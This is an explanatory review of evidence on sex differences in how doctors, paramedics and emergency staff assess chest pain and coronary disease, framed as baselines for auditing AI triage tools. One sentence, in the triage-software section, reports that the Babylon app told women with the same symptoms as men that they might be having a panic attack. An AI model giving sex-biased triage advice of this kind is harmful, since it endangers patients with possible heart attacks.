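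The argument about the probability of disease applies to that earlier step. Daniel Mark, one of Bickell's co-authors, led a 1994 study of outpatients whom cardiologists assessed with exercise tests. Fewer women than men went on to catheterization, but the women also had a lower estimated probability of coronary disease and fewer positive exercise tests. Mark's team concluded that these two differences explained the gap without any sex bias.

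This argument also applies to the Euro Heart Survey. Daly and colleagues adjusted for symptoms and illnesses, but a woman is less likely than a man with the same symptoms to have an obstructed artery. A sex difference in angiography rates can therefore remain after adjustment even when doctors estimate the risk correctly. How large a difference is justified depends on the estimates of that risk.

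### Pretest probability in a worked pair

Typical angina is a constricting discomfort in the chest, neck, jaw, shoulder or arm that comes on with exertion and eases within five minutes of rest or nitrates. For 55-year-olds with these symptoms, the 2019 guideline of the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) puts the chance of an obstructed artery at 32% for men and 13% for women (table reproduced in Bing, Singh and colleagues, 2020, *Validation of European Society of Cardiology pre-test probabilities for obstructive coronary artery*).

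The guideline recommended testing when the pretest probability was above 15%, advised against it below 5%, and left the decision to the doctor in between. So the man should have a test, while the woman's doctor may reasonably wait. An AI system that gave this advice would be following the guideline, but it would fail a paired test for equal treatment. Researchers have since used pretest probabilities to test GPT-4.

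The estimates have changed a great deal. Guideline Central's *ACC GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* reproduces an older American table that draws on work by Diamond and Forrester from 1979. The last row below gives the CT findings from SCOT-HEART, a trial in British cardiology clinics.

| Typical angina, aged 50 to 59 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| American table, from 1979 work | 93% | 73% |
| ESC 2013 | 77% | 47% |
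| ESC 2019 | 32% | 13% |
| Found on CT in SCOT-HEART | 57% | 18% |

Both estimates fell, but the woman's fell proportionally more. The man's chance was 1.3 times hers in the oldest table and 2.5 times hers in the 2019 table. In *Great debate*, Andreotti, Thiele and colleagues (2026) attribute the overall decline to doctors now referring many people at lower risk, which means the old figures overestimate disease.

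In SCOT-HEART, the 2019 table underestimated disease for both the men and the women in this comparison. The error was much larger for men, but it did not change whether a test was recommended, because their estimated 32% was already above the threshold. For women, the estimated 13% is just below the threshold and the observed 18% is just above it. However, the 18% comes from only 12 of 66 women, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 29%.

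Among the 3,755 patients Bing and colleagues analysed, 64% of the men and 19% of the women had a pretest probability above 15%. A system that recommended tests strictly by that threshold would have a sex gap of 45 percentage points, far larger than any gap in the two surveys of clinicians. The populations differ, since SCOT-HEART included many people with vaguer pain, but the comparison shows how large a gap a guideline can produce without any prejudice from doctors.

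The ESC (2024) has since replaced the table with a model that also counts risk factors. According to *2024 European Society of Cardiology guidelines for the management of chronic coronary* (Hirsch, Baur and colleagues, 2026), the model uses age, sex, a symptom score and the number of risk factors among smoking, high blood pressure, diabetes, abnormal blood lipids and family history. In one worked example, a man of 53 with four risk factors and exertional pain that does not ease promptly at rest has a likelihood of 17%. An ESC press release reports that about half of the people assessed for chest pain now have a likelihood of 5% or less, the level at which doctors should defer further testing. Under the 2019 model, 19% of people did.

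In *New Risk Factor-Weighted Clinical Likelihood (RF-CL) in Diagnosis of Chronic Coronary Syndrome*, Nurutdinov, Akselrod and colleagues (2026) applied the RF-CL model to 222 patients in Moscow. The median likelihood was 17% for men and 6% for women, although the two groups were similar in age and type of chest pain. More of the men smoked.

A higher score went with a positive stress test in men (area under the curve 0.723) but not in women (0.479, where 0.5 is chance). Few women had a positive test, so the result in women could easily be due to chance. It could also arise because the model predicts only obstructed arteries, and a stress test can be positive without an obstruction.

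### Angina without blocked arteries

All of these estimates count patients as diseased only if a large artery is obstructed, so they leave out angina caused by arterial spasm or small-vessel disease. According to the introduction to the 2024 guideline, which Wade reproduces, the older view was that angina required a fixed narrowing in a large or medium artery. The current definition of the disease includes the small vessels.

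Up to 50% of men and 70% of women with suspected coronary disease have no obstruction, according to Medicom's account of a talk on the guideline. Some of them have pain unrelated to the heart, but in others the heart muscle gets too little blood.

This undermines part of the case for sound judgement. A woman with small-vessel angina who has a CT scan is recorded as having no disease. Her result lowers the estimated likelihood of disease for the next woman with the same symptoms, who then becomes less likely to be tested. This circularity fits a comparison McGann (1994) made in *Sex Bias in the Treatment of Coronary Artery Disease* between sex bias in coronary care and the blind spot in the eye, where a viewer would insist that an object is not there.

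Martínez-Sellés and colleagues argue that neither the lower rate of disease in younger women nor the lower reliability of tests in women justifies investigating women less. Their editorial does not show that the tests women missed would have helped them. More angiograms and stents would do little for women with small-vessel disease. These women need tests of how their vessels function, which the 2024 guideline recommends when symptoms persist despite drug treatment.

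The objection is therefore a stronger criticism of care after a clear scan than of a lower rate of angiography. It also affects how testers score an AI system. If the label, the recorded answer they score against, is only whether an artery is obstructed, a system that dismisses a woman with small-vessel angina is scored as correct.

### The yield test

Researchers can look for a double standard without knowing any patient's pretest probability. They can compare men and women on diagnostic yield, the share of tested patients in whom the test finds disease. If doctors demanded stronger evidence before testing women, the yield should be higher in women. A lower yield in women would seem to rule out such a double standard.

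It does not rule out a double standard if men's and women's risks are spread differently. In this invented example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, doctors test men whose chance of disease is at least 20%, but women only if theirs is at least 30%.

| Chance of disease | Men | Men tested | Women | Women tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 0 | 700 | 0 |
| 25% | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
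| 70% | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

Doctors tested all 200 men with a 25% chance of disease but none of the 200 women with the same chance, so they missed about 50 women with disease. The yield test does not show that doctors required a higher chance of disease before testing women, because testing found disease in 55% of the men tested (330 of 600) and only 40% of the women (40 of 100).

The men's average is high because it includes 400 men with a 70% probability of disease. Any doctor would test those men, so their results don't show what threshold the doctors use. If the doctors dropped the double standard and tested everyone with a probability of at least 20%, the women's yield would fall to 90 of 300, or 30%, and a naive reader would conclude that the doctors were now testing women too freely.

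The spread of risk does differ between the sexes in practice, with 64% of men and 19% of women above the 2019 threshold. A lower yield in women is therefore weak evidence of fairness. A higher yield would be more informative, because women's generally lower risk tends to reduce their average yield.

### The same scan for women and men

A trial can avoid much of this difficulty by offering the test regardless of what the doctor thinks. SCOT-HEART randomly assigned 4,146 patients with suspected angina to standard care, either alone or with a CT scan of the coronary arteries. *Sex associations and computed tomography coronary angiography-guided management in patients with stable* (Mangion, Adamson and colleagues, 2019) compared the trial's 1,821 women with its 2,325 men. The average age was about 57 in both sexes.

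Before the CT scans, cardiologists had referred 16% of the men and 7% of the women for invasive angiography, so they referred men 2.2 times as often. They had referred more women than men for nuclear scans (13% and 6%), which suggests that some women were getting a different test rather than no test. The CT scans then found an obstructed artery in 35% of the men and 14% of the women who were scanned, a ratio of 2.6. The published percentages are slightly lower because they include people who never had the scan. On these figures, the sex difference in angiography referrals roughly matched the sex difference in disease.

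The scans also changed diagnoses. Of the patients cardiologists had thought had coronary disease, 27% of the women (103 of 377) and 7% of the men (41 of 605) lost the diagnosis. Of those thought not to have it, 14% of the women and 20% of the men gained the diagnosis. In this trial, cardiologists overdiagnosed coronary disease more often in women and missed it somewhat more often in men.

The Euro Heart Survey enrolled patients based on a cardiologist's clinical diagnosis. In SCOT-HEART, a third of the women diagnosed with angina from coronary disease no longer had that diagnosis after a CT scan, compared with 11% of the men. If European cardiologists made similar errors in 2002, many of the women in the survey had no obstruction, and part of the 13-point gap in angiography between men and women was reasonable. This would not justify the lower use of statins and antiplatelet drugs in women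 with confirmed disease.

The CT scan did not close the gap in angiography between men and women either. Over a median of 4.8 years, the gap was 12 percentage points with standard care (29.5% of men and 17.5% of women) and 14 points with CT. If doctors had been overlooking many women with obstructed arteries, scanning everyone should have narrowed the gap.

Revascularizations per angiogram are a rough measure of the yield of angiography. With standard care, the yield was 65% for men and 28% for women. With CT, it stayed at 65% for men and rose to 37% for women. A rise would be expected if the scan helped doctors choose which women to send for angiography, but this one is small enough to be chance. The measure also assumes that doctors treat equal disease equally, which is part of what is in dispute. In the CT group, there were 65 revascularizations for every 100 men with an obstruction on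 the scan and 50 for every 100 women with one. This difference may be because more of the men with an obstruction had disease in several arteries (58%, compared with 43% of the women).

After CT, doctors changed drugs for angina symptoms in 12% of the women and 7% of the men, often by stopping them. They changed preventive drugs in 18% of each sex. Mangion and colleagues found no sex differences in symptoms or quality of life at six weeks or six months, which is mildly reassuring about the women whose drugs were stopped.

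Fewer patients in the CT group died of coronary disease or had a heart attack. These events occurred in 11 women with CT and 22 without (hazard ratio 0.50, 0.24 to 1.04), and in 37 men with CT and 59 without (0.63, 0.42 to 0.95). The benefit looks similar in both sexes, but the 33 events among women were too few to detect a moderate difference between the sexes.

All of these patients had already reached a cardiology clinic, and the Liverpool patients had a firm diagnosis of angina. None of these studies includes women whose doctors put their chest pain down to anxiety or indigestion at the first visit.

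## Chest pain in general practice, ambulances and emergency departments

Most people who see a doctor about chest pain do not have heart disease, but at the first visit nobody knows who does. To study how doctors handle this uncertainty, researchers have to enrol patients by complaint instead of diagnosis, which also brings in the women whom heart attack registries and angina surveys leave out.

### Family doctors in Switzerland

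Clerc Liaudat and colleagues (2018) used such data from TOPIC (Thoracic Pain in Community), a Swiss cohort. Between February and June 2001, 58 family doctors and five residents at a university clinic enrolled consecutive patients who mentioned chest pain, even as a secondary complaint (352 women and 320 men). At four points in the consultation, the doctors noted how serious they thought the pain was. They also reported on tests, referrals and diagnoses after 3 and 12 months.

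Women and men described similar pain. Only 4.9% of patients had pain that was both behind the breastbone and brought on by effort, and 67.6% had neither feature. But the women were about three years older than the men, and more of them had no known risk factors for heart disease (34.5%, against 25.5% of men). Pressing on the chest reproduced the pain in 51.7% of the women and 39.1% of the men. Pain that can be reproduced this way usually points to a cause in the muscles or ribs.

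The doctors' initial suspicion did not differ significantly by sex. They at first considered 62% of cases probably benign and 24% potentially serious, and they tended to become less worried as the consultation went on. They ordered an urgent ECG or a blood test for heart damage for 30.6% of the men and 26.9% of the women, a difference that could be due to chance.

A clear gap appeared only in the follow-up. Over 12 months, the doctors referred 53 men (16.6%) and 26 women (7.4%) to a cardiologist, so men's odds of referral were 2.49 times women's. Adjusting for age and risk factors reduced the ratio to 2.30. Adjusting also for the pain, the examination and the doctor's characteristics gave a ratio of 2.43 (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 4.58). The variables listed for the final model do not include whether pressing on the chest reproduced the pain, so the sex difference in that finding may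 explain part of the gap.

After a year, 108 patients (16.1%) had a cardiovascular diagnosis, 17.5% of the men and 14.8% of the women. Most of them, 39 women and 35 men, had stable angina. One woman and three men had had a heart attack.

At face value, the doctors seem to have referred too few women. About 52 women had cardiovascular disease but only 26 women got a referral, so at least half of the women with disease got none. Among men, there were nearly as many referrals (53) as cases of disease (56).

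But the diagnoses came mainly from the same family doctors, with some review by the investigators. Some women with heart disease may have gone undiagnosed because nobody referred them, in which case the true gap in care was even wider. Or the doctors may have diagnosed angina in women whose arteries would have looked open on a scan, as cardiologists in SCOT-HEART often did. Clerc Liaudat and colleagues call the difference a strong sex bias but concede that they cannot tell whether doctors investigated women too little or men too much.

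*Gender bias revisited* covers 1,212 consecutive chest pain patients at 74 German family practices in 2005 and 2006. An independent panel decided six months later what had caused each patient's pain. Before adjustment, men's odds of referral to a cardiologist were 1.13 times women's (0.80 to 1.60), and their odds of an exercise test were 1.83 times women's. Adjusting for age and risk factors alone did not reduce the exercise test ratio, but it fell to 1.21 (0.62 to 2.36) once the researchers adjusted for a clinical score for coronary disease.

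The German interval is wide enough to include a sizeable gap. Still, the Swiss ratio alone would be a very lenient human baseline for an audit.

### Ambulances in Victoria

Dawson, Nehme and colleagues (2023), in *Sex Differences in Epidemiology, Care, and Outcomes*, linked ambulance, hospital and death records for 256,901 ambulance attendances for chest pain in the Australian state of Victoria from January 2015 to June 2019. Half of the attendances were for women. After adjustment, paramedics were less likely to give women aspirin or pain relief, record a 12-lead ECG, insert an intravenous line and take them to hospital. At the hospital, women were less likely to be handed over and seen within the target times. Women with an acute coronary syndrome were less likely than men to have angiography or be admitted to a cardiac or intensive care unit.

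Some of these gaps are easier to defend than others. Aspirin helps if a clot is blocking a coronary artery, but it can cause bleeding, so a paramedic who correctly judges a heart attack to be less likely might withhold it. The American College of Cardiology's *Sex Differences in Acute Chest Pain Care* (2023) notes that women with chest pain were less likely than men to have cardiovascular disease.

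That argument does not work for the ECG, which is quick and harmless and helps the paramedic find out whether the heart is the cause. It does not work well for pain relief either, because the pain-relief measure applied to patients who rated their pain above 2 out of 10, whatever its cause, according to the American College of Cardiology. However, the measure did count nitrates, which paramedics give when they suspect angina.

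Women's symptoms may have made the diagnosis harder. ACP Hospitalist's *Acute chest pain in women vs. men treated differently* (2023) reports that 37.1% of women and 32.4% of men had at least two symptoms besides chest pain, and that women more often had nausea or vomiting, palpitations, dizziness and headache. The cardiologist John Brush, quoted by the limbic, thinks this variety may have contributed to errors and delays. The variety might explain why a paramedic skips the ECG, but all of these patients had chest pain, which is reason enough to do one.

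The limbic also reports that women's risk of dying within 30 days was 33% lower than men's overall, but 24% higher among patients with a STEMI. Fewer women had a dangerous illness to begin with, so their lower overall risk does not show that their care was adequate. Brush suspects that delays killed women with a STEMI, which is plausible because a late ECG would do the most harm in those cases. But women with a STEMI are also older and sicker on average, which could also explain their higher risk.

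### Angiography after an emergency visit

Sanfilippo, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Invasive Coronary Angiography after Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments*, searched emergency records from January 2016 to March 2017 at Western Australia's large public teaching hospitals for the words "chest pain". They found 16,974 adults, about half of them women. Within 90 days of the first visit, 12.3% of the men and 6.1% of the women had angiography. For both sexes, 84% of the procedures took place in the first week.

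After adjustment for age, remoteness of the patient's home, emergency diagnosis and troponin result, men's odds of angiography were 1.89 times women's (1.65 to 2.18). The raw percentages give a ratio of about 2.2, so these factors explain only a small part of the gap.

The adjusted ratio could be too low because the emergency diagnosis is a doctor's judgement. If a doctor mistakes a woman's unstable angina for harmless chest pain, the model compares her with men given the same diagnosis, so the ratio does not reflect the mistake.

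It could also be too high. The researchers had no ECGs or descriptions of symptoms. They also left previous heart disease out of the model because it overlapped with the emergency diagnosis. More of the men had such a history, and it matters to the decision. Of the patients who had an angiogram despite normal troponin, 46.9% had known coronary disease.

Sanfilippo and colleagues argue that doctors would consider few factors beyond those in the model, because its C statistic was 0.89. This statistic measures how well a model separates patients who had the procedure from those who did not, and 0.5 is no better than chance. But a model can predict well and still omit a factor that differs between women and men.

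A newer American cohort had a much smaller adjusted difference. ReachMD's *Sex Differences in Acute Chest Pain Care in a US ED Cohort* (2026) describes 40,979 chest pain patients seen in 2021 at 25 emergency departments that used a standard troponin protocol. The researchers adjusted for cardiovascular risk and the first troponin result. The table gives the inverse of their published women-to-men ratios.

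| Setting | Care | Men | Women | Sex gap (points) | Men's adjusted odds relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2001 | Referral to a cardiologist within 12 months | 16.6% | 7.4% | 9.2 | 2.43 |
| Western Australia, 2016–2017 | Invasive angiography within 90 days | 12.3% | 6.1% | 6.2 | 1.89 |
| United States, 2021 | Stress test, CT scan or angiography within 30 days | 19.6% | 14.9% | 4.7 | 1.08 |
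| United States, 2021 | Hospitalization within 30 days | 36.0% | 30.2% | 5.8 | 1.08 |

The Australian and American testing figures are not directly comparable. The American researchers counted any heart test, whereas women who have a stress test or CT scan instead of an invasive angiogram would look untested in the Australian data. Even so, the difference between the figures makes it risky to use the Australian ratio as a general baseline.

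In the American cohort, 5.2% of men and 2.4% of women died or had a heart attack within 30 days. Doctors tested about four men for every man who had one of these outcomes, and about six women for every woman who did. By that measure, they tested women more readily than their risk required. But the measure depends on the count of heart attacks, which leaves out any that nobody recognized.

### "Seven times more likely"

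*Young Women Are 7 Times More Likely Than Men* (Cassella, July 2026), an article on the news site ScienceAlert, repeats a claim that its headline and text describe differently. The headline is about women sent home during a heart attack, but the text is about US women under 55 sent home from emergency departments "without proper cardiac testing". The text links to two sources.

One link leads to a 2022 study of patients aged 18 to 55 in the *Journal of the American Heart Association*. The American Heart Association's *Women and Black adults wait longer to be seen in the ER* (2022) reports that women in the study waited longer, had a less thorough evaluation and were less likely to be admitted than men, but it doesn't mention a sevenfold difference. According to Physician's Weekly (2022), 1.4% of the patients were having a heart attack. The other link leads to *Ms. Diagnosed*, a page by the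 patient organization WomenHeart that credits the sevenfold figure to the same journal without naming a study.

The figure almost certainly comes from *Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department* (Pope, Aufderheide and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2000), which studied 10,689 patients with chest pain or similar symptoms at ten US hospitals. *Failure to Admit Chest Pain Patients with Acute Ischemia* reports that the data date from May to December 1993, that the researchers asked patients who had gone home to return within one to three days for another ECG and blood test, and that 99% of patients had follow-up. Because of this follow-up, the study could find heart attacks that ordinary hospital records miss.

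The hospitals mistakenly sent home 41 of the 1,855 patients with a heart attack or unstable angina. These were 19 of the 889 with a heart attack and 22 of the 966 with unstable angina. The sevenfold claim is based on these 41 patients, only some of whom were women under 55. Women under 55 had an odds ratio of 6.7 for being sent home, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 32.5.

This estimate is very imprecise. If the hospitals sent home 2% of the patients in the comparison group, an odds ratio of 6.7 would mean that they sent home 12% of the younger women, but the interval allows anything from about 3% to 40%. Almost any AI system that sends younger women home more often than men could therefore be described as no worse than this baseline.

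The claim has also changed in the retelling. The Vindicator's *WOMEN'S HEART ATTACKS Unseen health risks* still had 6.7. Heart Sisters' *Heart attack misdiagnosis in women* (2009), a patient's blog, rounded it to seven and named the right journal. Later versions have the wrong journal and two further errors:

- **"During a heart attack":** Pope and colleagues found the association in heart attacks and unstable angina combined. For heart attacks alone, their abstract lists being nonwhite and having a normal or unclear ECG as predictors, but not being a younger woman. With only 19 missed heart attacks, they could easily have overlooked a real difference.
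- **"Without proper cardiac testing":** the 6.7 is about being sent home, whatever tests the patient had. Harrigan, in *Missed ED Diagnosis of Acute Coronary Syndrome*, notes that 53% of the patients with missed heart attacks had normal or unclear ECGs, so many of them had been tested.

The study is good evidence that American hospitals in 1993 missed few heart attacks overall and may have missed more in younger women. It provides little evidence about today's hospitals, which use far more sensitive blood tests.

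### What triage software faces

Someone who describes chest pain to a chatbot has no troponin result, usually no ECG and often no diagnosis. The chatbot has to recommend, from the description, whether the person should call an ambulance, see a doctor this week or stay at home. Family doctors, paramedics and triage nurses make much the same decision, so studies of their behaviour are closer to the chatbot's task than registries of confirmed heart attacks are.

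The British Heart Foundation says that Babylon, an AI-powered app, advised men to go to an emergency department to rule out a heart attack, but told women with the same symptoms and history that they might be having a panic attack, best treated at home.

*Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments* covers 64,404 patients in Western Australia from 2016 to 2020. Staff were less likely to place women than men in the most urgent triage category and more likely to place women in the third or fourth, even when the researchers compared similar women and men. But among matched patients who then had an acute coronary syndrome or died within 30 days, the difference was not statistically significant. Staff may have recognized the sickest women as readily as the sickest men, or this group may have been too small to show a difference.

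The right decision in such cases is hard to judge, partly because serious disease is rare. A program that told all 672 Swiss patients they were not having a heart attack would have been right about at least 668 of them (99.4%) but would have missed every heart attack. A program that sent everyone to hospital would have missed none but caused hundreds of needless visits. Accuracy alone is not enough to choose between them, because the choice depends on how many needless visits are acceptable to avoid one missed heart attack.

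A bad outcome does not prove that the decision was wrong. In the Western Australian cohort, 0.4% of the patients sent home had a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome within 30 days. If a doctor sends home 1,000 patients who each have that risk, about four will be diagnosed with a heart attack or unstable angina within 30 days, even if sending all 1,000 home was reasonable. An auditor who judges the decisions by later diagnosis will count those four as errors.

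Women's lower average risk complicates the comparison further. Manten, Hummel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes* that Dutch protocols for urgent chest pain calls make no allowance for possible sex differences. In the American cohort, women's adjusted odds of death or a heart attack within 30 days were 0.65 times men's, which suggests how large an allowance might be. If a man's risk is 5%, a similar woman's would be about 3.3%. That difference might justify choosing a different test later on, but both risks are far too high to advise either patient to stay at home.

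## Actors with chest pain: experiments on doctors from 1999 to 2025

The 53 men and 26 women whom Swiss family doctors referred to a cardiologist differed in more than their sex, and statistical adjustment can't remove every difference. Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment in which actors of both sexes perform the same script and each doctor watches one of the recordings, chosen at random. If the doctors then advise the men and the women differently, by more than chance would explain, the cause must be a difference between the recordings.

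### One case in 144 versions

*The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999) reported the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers recruited 720 primary-care doctors at two national meetings in the United States in 1996 and 1997, offering a gift of food as an incentive. Each doctor spent about ten minutes on a single patient at a computer in the exhibit hall. The doctors knew that the study was about clinical decisions, but not that it was mainly about race and sex.

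The patient varied by sex, race (Black or white), age (55 or 70), coronary risk (low or high), type of chest pain (definite angina, possible angina or pain unlike angina) and stress test result (one of three), which made 144 versions. Five doctors saw each version, so 180 doctors saw each combination of race and sex.

Eight actors recorded the interviews, one for each combination of sex, race and age. They followed one script for each type of pain, wore identical gowns and made the same hand movements. The patients' insurance and job also did not vary by sex or race.

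After the video, the doctor estimated the chance that the patient had a coronary artery narrowed by at least 70%, and could ask for a stress test. The program then showed a stress test result, which was abnormal in every version. The doctor gave a second estimate and decided whether to refer the patient for catheterization.

Before the stress test, the doctors estimated the chance of disease at 69.2% for men and 64.1% for women. A lower estimate for women is reasonable, because women with the same symptoms have obstructed arteries less often. After the stress test, the estimates were 87.5% for men and 86.1% for women, a difference that could be due to chance. But the doctors referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women, a difference of 5.9 percentage points.

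When these doctors decided whether to refer patients, they thought the women almost as likely as the men to be ill. This weakens the argument that they referred women less often out of sound judgement. Even after Schulman and colleagues adjusted for each doctor's second estimate of the likelihood of illness, women's odds of referral were 0.6 times men's (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 0.9).

### An odds ratio of 0.6

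The press made that ratio sound like a much bigger effect. California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, a news digest from February 1999, repeated the widespread claim that women and Black people were 40% less likely to be referred than men and white people. The trade article *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999) reported that women got 60% of the referrals that men got, and Black women 40% of those that white men got.

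The published 0.6 is an odds ratio, which makes the gap between men and women look larger than it was. The doctors referred 326 of the 360 men and 305 of the 360 women. The odds of referral were therefore 326 to 34, or 9.6, for men and 305 to 55, or 5.5, for women. The ratio of those odds is 0.58, which rounds to 0.6. The referral rates were 90.6% for men and 84.7% for women, a ratio of about 0.93, so women were about 7% less likely than men to be referred.

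| Measure | Men | Women | Women relative to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of referral | 9.6 | 5.5 | 0.58 |
| Rate of referral | 90.6% | 84.7% | 0.93 |
| Rate of no referral | 9.4% | 15.3% | 1.6 |

The ratio of referral rates, 0.93, can mislead too, because it will be close to 1 whenever nearly everybody is referred. The last row shows that doctors declined to refer women 1.6 times as often as men, and someone who thinks every patient in the study needed the test would regard that as the relevant figure. Reporting the two referral percentages together avoids both problems.

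### Where the gap lay

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published a critique in the same journal that July. According to Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999), they objected to the odds ratio and argued that Schulman and colleagues had reported the wrong comparison. The rates for the four patient groups show why.

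| Patients | Referral rate | Odds of referral relative to white men (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 91% | 1.0 |
| Black men | 91% | 1.0 (0.5 to 2.1) |
| White women | 91% | 1.0 (0.5 to 2.1) |
| Black women | 78% | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.7) |

The doctors referred white women exactly as often as white men. Men received 21 more referrals than women in total, and the entire difference was due to fewer referrals for Black women. The 84.7% referral rate for "women" averaged Black women with white women, and the 84.7% for "Black patients" averaged Black women with Black men, which is why the overall results for sex and race were identical.

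Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, because the effect of a patient's sex depends on the patient's race. The odds ratios were 1.0 for white women and Black men and 0.4 for Black women. If sex and race had acted separately, each with an odds ratio of 0.6, the ratios would have been 0.6 for white women and Black men and about 0.36 for Black women.

The interaction is less certain than it looks in the table, because its P value was 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The interval for white women is also wide. If the rate in white men is 91%, the rate in white women could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. The study found no bias against white women, but it could have missed a gap of several percentage points.

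Schwartz and her co-authors also rejected the assumption that catheterization is always the best care. Schulman had told reporters that all of the patients should have been referred. But a third of the recordings used the script for pain unlike angina, and the doctors still referred 83.8% of those patients. If some of these referrals were unnecessary, a few of the Black women may have been better off without a referral. An abnormal stress test, though, is a reason to investigate further whatever the pain feels like.

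This last objection affects who got the worse care, but it does not explain why doctors gave different advice on the same script and test results. The doctors failed the standard of equal treatment. Judging how badly they failed by the standard of medical evidence, and in which direction, requires deciding which patients needed the test.

By then, the White House had held meetings about the study and there was talk of congressional hearings. California Healthline later reported that Schulman's group conceded that the odds ratios had probably caused confusion. The journal's editors took responsibility and accepted that the evidence of racism and sexism had been overstated. The president of the Association of Black Cardiologists replied that there was a difference in care, regardless of how it was reported.

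That reply is fair for Black women, because their 13-point gap from white men (P = 0.004) is hard to attribute to chance. But the doctors might not have treated other Black women the same way.

### Two actors per group

Only two actors played the Black women, one aged 55 and one aged 70. Random assignment made the groups of doctors comparable but did not remove differences between the actors. If something in one actor's manner reassured the doctors, it would appear in the results as an effect of race and sex. A rate of 78% for the pair could mean 78% for each of them, or 91% for one and 65% for the other.

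The doctors did notice differences between the actors. They rated each patient on scales from −3 to 3. On the scale from sad to happy, the Black women averaged 0.67 and the white women −0.20. The Black women also had the highest average for friendliness. A doctor might well think that a cheerful patient is less ill.

Schulman and colleagues repeated the analysis with these ratings included, and the main results did not change. That counts against the explanation, although a few ratings capture only part of how a person comes across. The researchers also argued that randomization keeps their tests of race and sex valid even if the ratings missed something. That is true for the difference between the recordings, but whether the difference extends to women who were not recorded depends on the number of actors rather than the number of doctors.

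By chance, women also made up a larger share of the doctors who saw a Black woman (41%) than of those who saw the other patients (27% to 30%). Adjusting for the doctors' characteristics did not change the results either.

The scoping review *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations* reports a common recommendation to use at least five different representations of each factor in studies where every participant judges several cases. Each doctor in Schulman's study judged only one case, but the same reasoning applies, because the result depends less on any one person when more people portray each group.

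### Doctors in their own practices

Schulman's doctors were volunteers at a convention and may have been better informed than doctors who did not attend. *Women and men with coronary heart disease in three countries* (Bönte, von dem Knesebeck and colleagues, 2008) used random samples of primary-care doctors in the United States, Britain and Germany, with 128 in each country. Between 60% and 65% of the eligible doctors agreed to take part. Each doctor watched one video in their own practice during a working day, then answered questions in an interview.

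The actors again varied in sex, age, race and social status, and all followed the same script. The patient described chest pain that got worse with exertion and eased with rest, and pressed a clenched fist to the breastbone, a gesture that doctors associate with heart pain. As a distraction, the patient also said that stress and eating made the pain worse. The doctors had no test results, so they were at a much earlier stage than Schulman's.

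In the three countries combined, doctors named coronary disease as a possible diagnosis more often for men, and were more certain of it. British and German doctors were also more likely to refer men to a cardiologist or specialist clinic. In the United States, no difference in treatment was statistically significant.

The American result does not contradict Schulman. With 128 doctors per country, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 25 percentage points and would probably have missed a gap of 6 points. Even with all 384 doctors combined, the gap had to be 14.5 points for an 80% chance of detection.

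Doctors may be partly right to be less certain about women at this stage, when they have only symptoms to go on. Maserejian, Lutfey and McKinlay (2009) use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging individual patients by how common the disease is in their sex. Bönte and colleagues found a larger sex difference in diagnosis for 55-year-old patients than for 75-year-olds. Such reasoning would produce this pattern, because women's risk catches up with men's as they age.

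But in all three countries, the doctors also asked men about smoking significantly more often than they asked women. Women's lower prevalence of heart disease cannot justify this. Women generally develop the disease later than men, but smoking cancels that delay, so a doctor who doesn't ask a woman about smoking can't tell whether the lower average risk applies to her.

### A white man and a Black woman

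Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues (2021), in *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations*, used only two recordings, one of a white man and one of a Black woman. Both actors appeared to be about 65, wore the same clothes and spoke the same lines. The patient had felt oddly tired and a little short of breath after a walk, had recovered after sitting down, and did not think it was a big deal. The researchers describe this as a case of chest pain, although the spoken script doesn't mention pain. An electrocardiogram with subtle abnormalities came with the video.

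Through social media and a hospital training programme, the researchers recruited 840 American clinicians, who took part on a phone app in 2019. Each clinician first estimated the patient's chance of a major cardiac event within 30 days. The best answer was 16%, based on a standard risk score. The clinician then chose one of four plans:

- **Return in a week:** low-dose aspirin and a second appointment, which the researchers considered unsafe.
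- **Stress test:** low-dose aspirin and a test within two to three days, which was still too slow.
- **Emergency department:** full-dose aspirin and immediate evaluation, the correct answer.
- **Catheterization:** full-dose aspirin and an urgent invasive procedure, which was too much without a troponin result.

In their first answers, 22% of the clinicians chose the emergency department for the white man and 14% chose it for the Black woman (P = 0.02). The unsafe plan was chosen by 23.4% for the man and 29.9% for the woman. The clinicians estimated risk about equally accurately for the two patients. As in Schulman's experiment, doctors' decisions about care differed between the patients even though their risk estimates were similar.

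A comparison with Schulman's study also shows that an odds ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Centola and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.56 for the correct plan for the Black woman relative to the white man, close to the 0.58 for women in Schulman's study. But the rates of getting the correct plan were 14% for the Black woman and 22% for the white man, so she was 36% less likely to get it. In Schulman's study, women were 7% less likely to get a referral. These relative differences are so far apart because nearly all of Schulman's patients got the referral and few of Centola's got the correct plan. The gaps in percentage points are similar, at 8 in Centola's study and 6 in Schulman's.

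The two studies also score the decision differently. Schulman and colleagues treated more catheterization as more favourable, while Centola and colleagues counted urgent catheterization as a mistake. Each choice is reasonable for its own case, since Schulman's patients already had an abnormal stress test. But a doctor or AI system that tends to send men for invasive procedures more often than women would look biased against women in the first study and would make more errors about men in the second.

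### Changing the answers through colleagues

The main purpose of the 2021 experiment was to reduce the gap. The researchers randomly placed two-thirds of the clinicians in networks of 40, in which each person had four anonymous contacts. In the second and third rounds, these clinicians watched the video again, saw their contacts' average risk estimate and could change their answers. They never saw which plan their contacts had chosen. The other third answered alone in all three rounds. Everyone whose final plan was correct received $30, and the rest received nothing.

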